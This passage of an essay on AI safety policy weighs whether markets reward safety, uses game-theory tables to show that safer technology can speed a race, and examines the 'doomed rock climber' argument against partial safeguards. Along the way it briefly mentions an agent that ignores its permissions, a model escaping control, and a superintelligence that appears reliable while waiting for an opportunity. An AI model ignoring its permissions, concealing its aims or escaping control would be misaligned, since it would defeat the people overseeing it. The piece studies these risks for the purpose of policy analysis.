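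Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that customers mostly use these models for tasks in which mistakes do little harm or a person checks the result. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also fits their view, since few businesses want an agent that ignores its permissions. But these examples concern faults that customers notice. When a car crashes, people see it at once and know whose car it was. A model could be useful every day for ten years while carrying a 1% chance each year of escaping control, and its sales would not reflect the danger. A superintelligence waiting for an opportunity might even seem unusually reliable.

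*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* accepts that customers will pay for more safety as they give AI more important work, but it expects markets to adapt too slowly for us to rely on them. The descriptive reading therefore explains what happened to robotaxis better than it predicts what companies would do with a superintelligence.

### How better safety can make a race riskier

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model competitors who want to be first to use a powerful but risky technology. They find that making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because it encourages the competitors to use the technology earlier.

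A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two companies are close to building a superintelligence. Each company values launching safely first at 100, its rival launching safely first at 60, and a catastrophe at 0. If both wait to do more safety work, each has an even chance of being first, so a safe launch is worth 80 to each on average. Researchers then publish a technique that makes every launch safer.

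| | Before the technique | After the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of launching now | 50% | 20% |
| Risk of launching after waiting | 5% | 2% |
| Value of launching now while the rival waits | 50 | 80 |
| Value to each company if both wait | 76 | 78.4 |

Before the technique is available, each company prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. Afterwards, each does better by launching now, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 20% and lowers each company's expected payoff from 76 to 64. Anthropic cited similar competitive pressure when it dropped its promise to pause.

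Binder also worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

None of this shows that safety research usually backfires. If the technique had cut the risk from an immediate launch to 3%, the companies would still have rushed, but the world would have been safer than before. Research can do harm when it makes an immediate launch safe enough to tempt a company but still riskier than a patient one. Evidence from other fields suggests that people rarely offset the whole benefit of a safety measure by taking more risks. Studies have found that seat belts save many lives, although Sam Peltzman, the critic of the 1962 drug amendments, had argued in 1975 that drivers wearing them took enough extra risks to cancel out the benefit.

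Sharing the benefits can also help. If the companies agreed to make coming second worth 70 instead of 60, waiting would be worth 83.3 to each of them after the technique, compared with 80 for rushing. Both would then wait as long as they trusted each other, and inspections could provide some of that trust.

### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a different argument against partial protection. They describe a climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, which would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that AI may be similar. If a serious failure is certain, and failures get worse as systems become more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes it worse.

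The argument applies only to safety measures that let a technology become more powerful before it fails. It doesn't apply to sterilising a scalpel or following a maintenance checklist for an aircraft, because neither precaution makes the technology more dangerous later. Nielsen makes the same kind of complaint about ChatGPT, that the training that made the model safer also helped to start the AI race.

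Suppose developers pass through four levels of capability, at which a failure would do harm of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Suppose also that they stop for good after the first failure. The expected harm then depends on the chance of failure at each level:

| Chance of failure at each level | Expected harm if the first failure stops development | Expected harm if development continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
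| 50% | 78 | 556 |
| 25% | 122 | 278 |
| 5% | 48 | 56 |

In the middle column, cutting the chance of failure from 50% to 25% makes things worse, as Cappelen and colleagues predict, because developers are less likely to have a small accident that stops them in time. But cutting it to 5% makes things better, because they will probably get through all four levels without a failure. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain.

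Cappelen and colleagues defend that premise by pointing out that safety depends on fallible people and devices. They add that preventing all harm requires great precision, whereas causing harm does not. Even if protection usually kept ahead of the danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't establish that an irreversible failure is certain, particularly if developers can stop at a level they know how to control.

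The last column of the table suggests another reply. If small accidents don't stop developers, preventing those accidents always reduces the harm. So far, this describes AI fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face, probably the most alarming incident up to that time, led to pauses of only a few weeks. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures would also soften the fall, like handles that the climber can grab on the way down. Isolating the computers that run a model might do this, since it makes escape less likely and can limit the damage from a failure.

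Their argument counts more against rules that let development continue behind imperfect safeguards than against the claim that safety must be proven before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the climbing analogy, that claim means the climber should stay on the ground until she can climb without falling.
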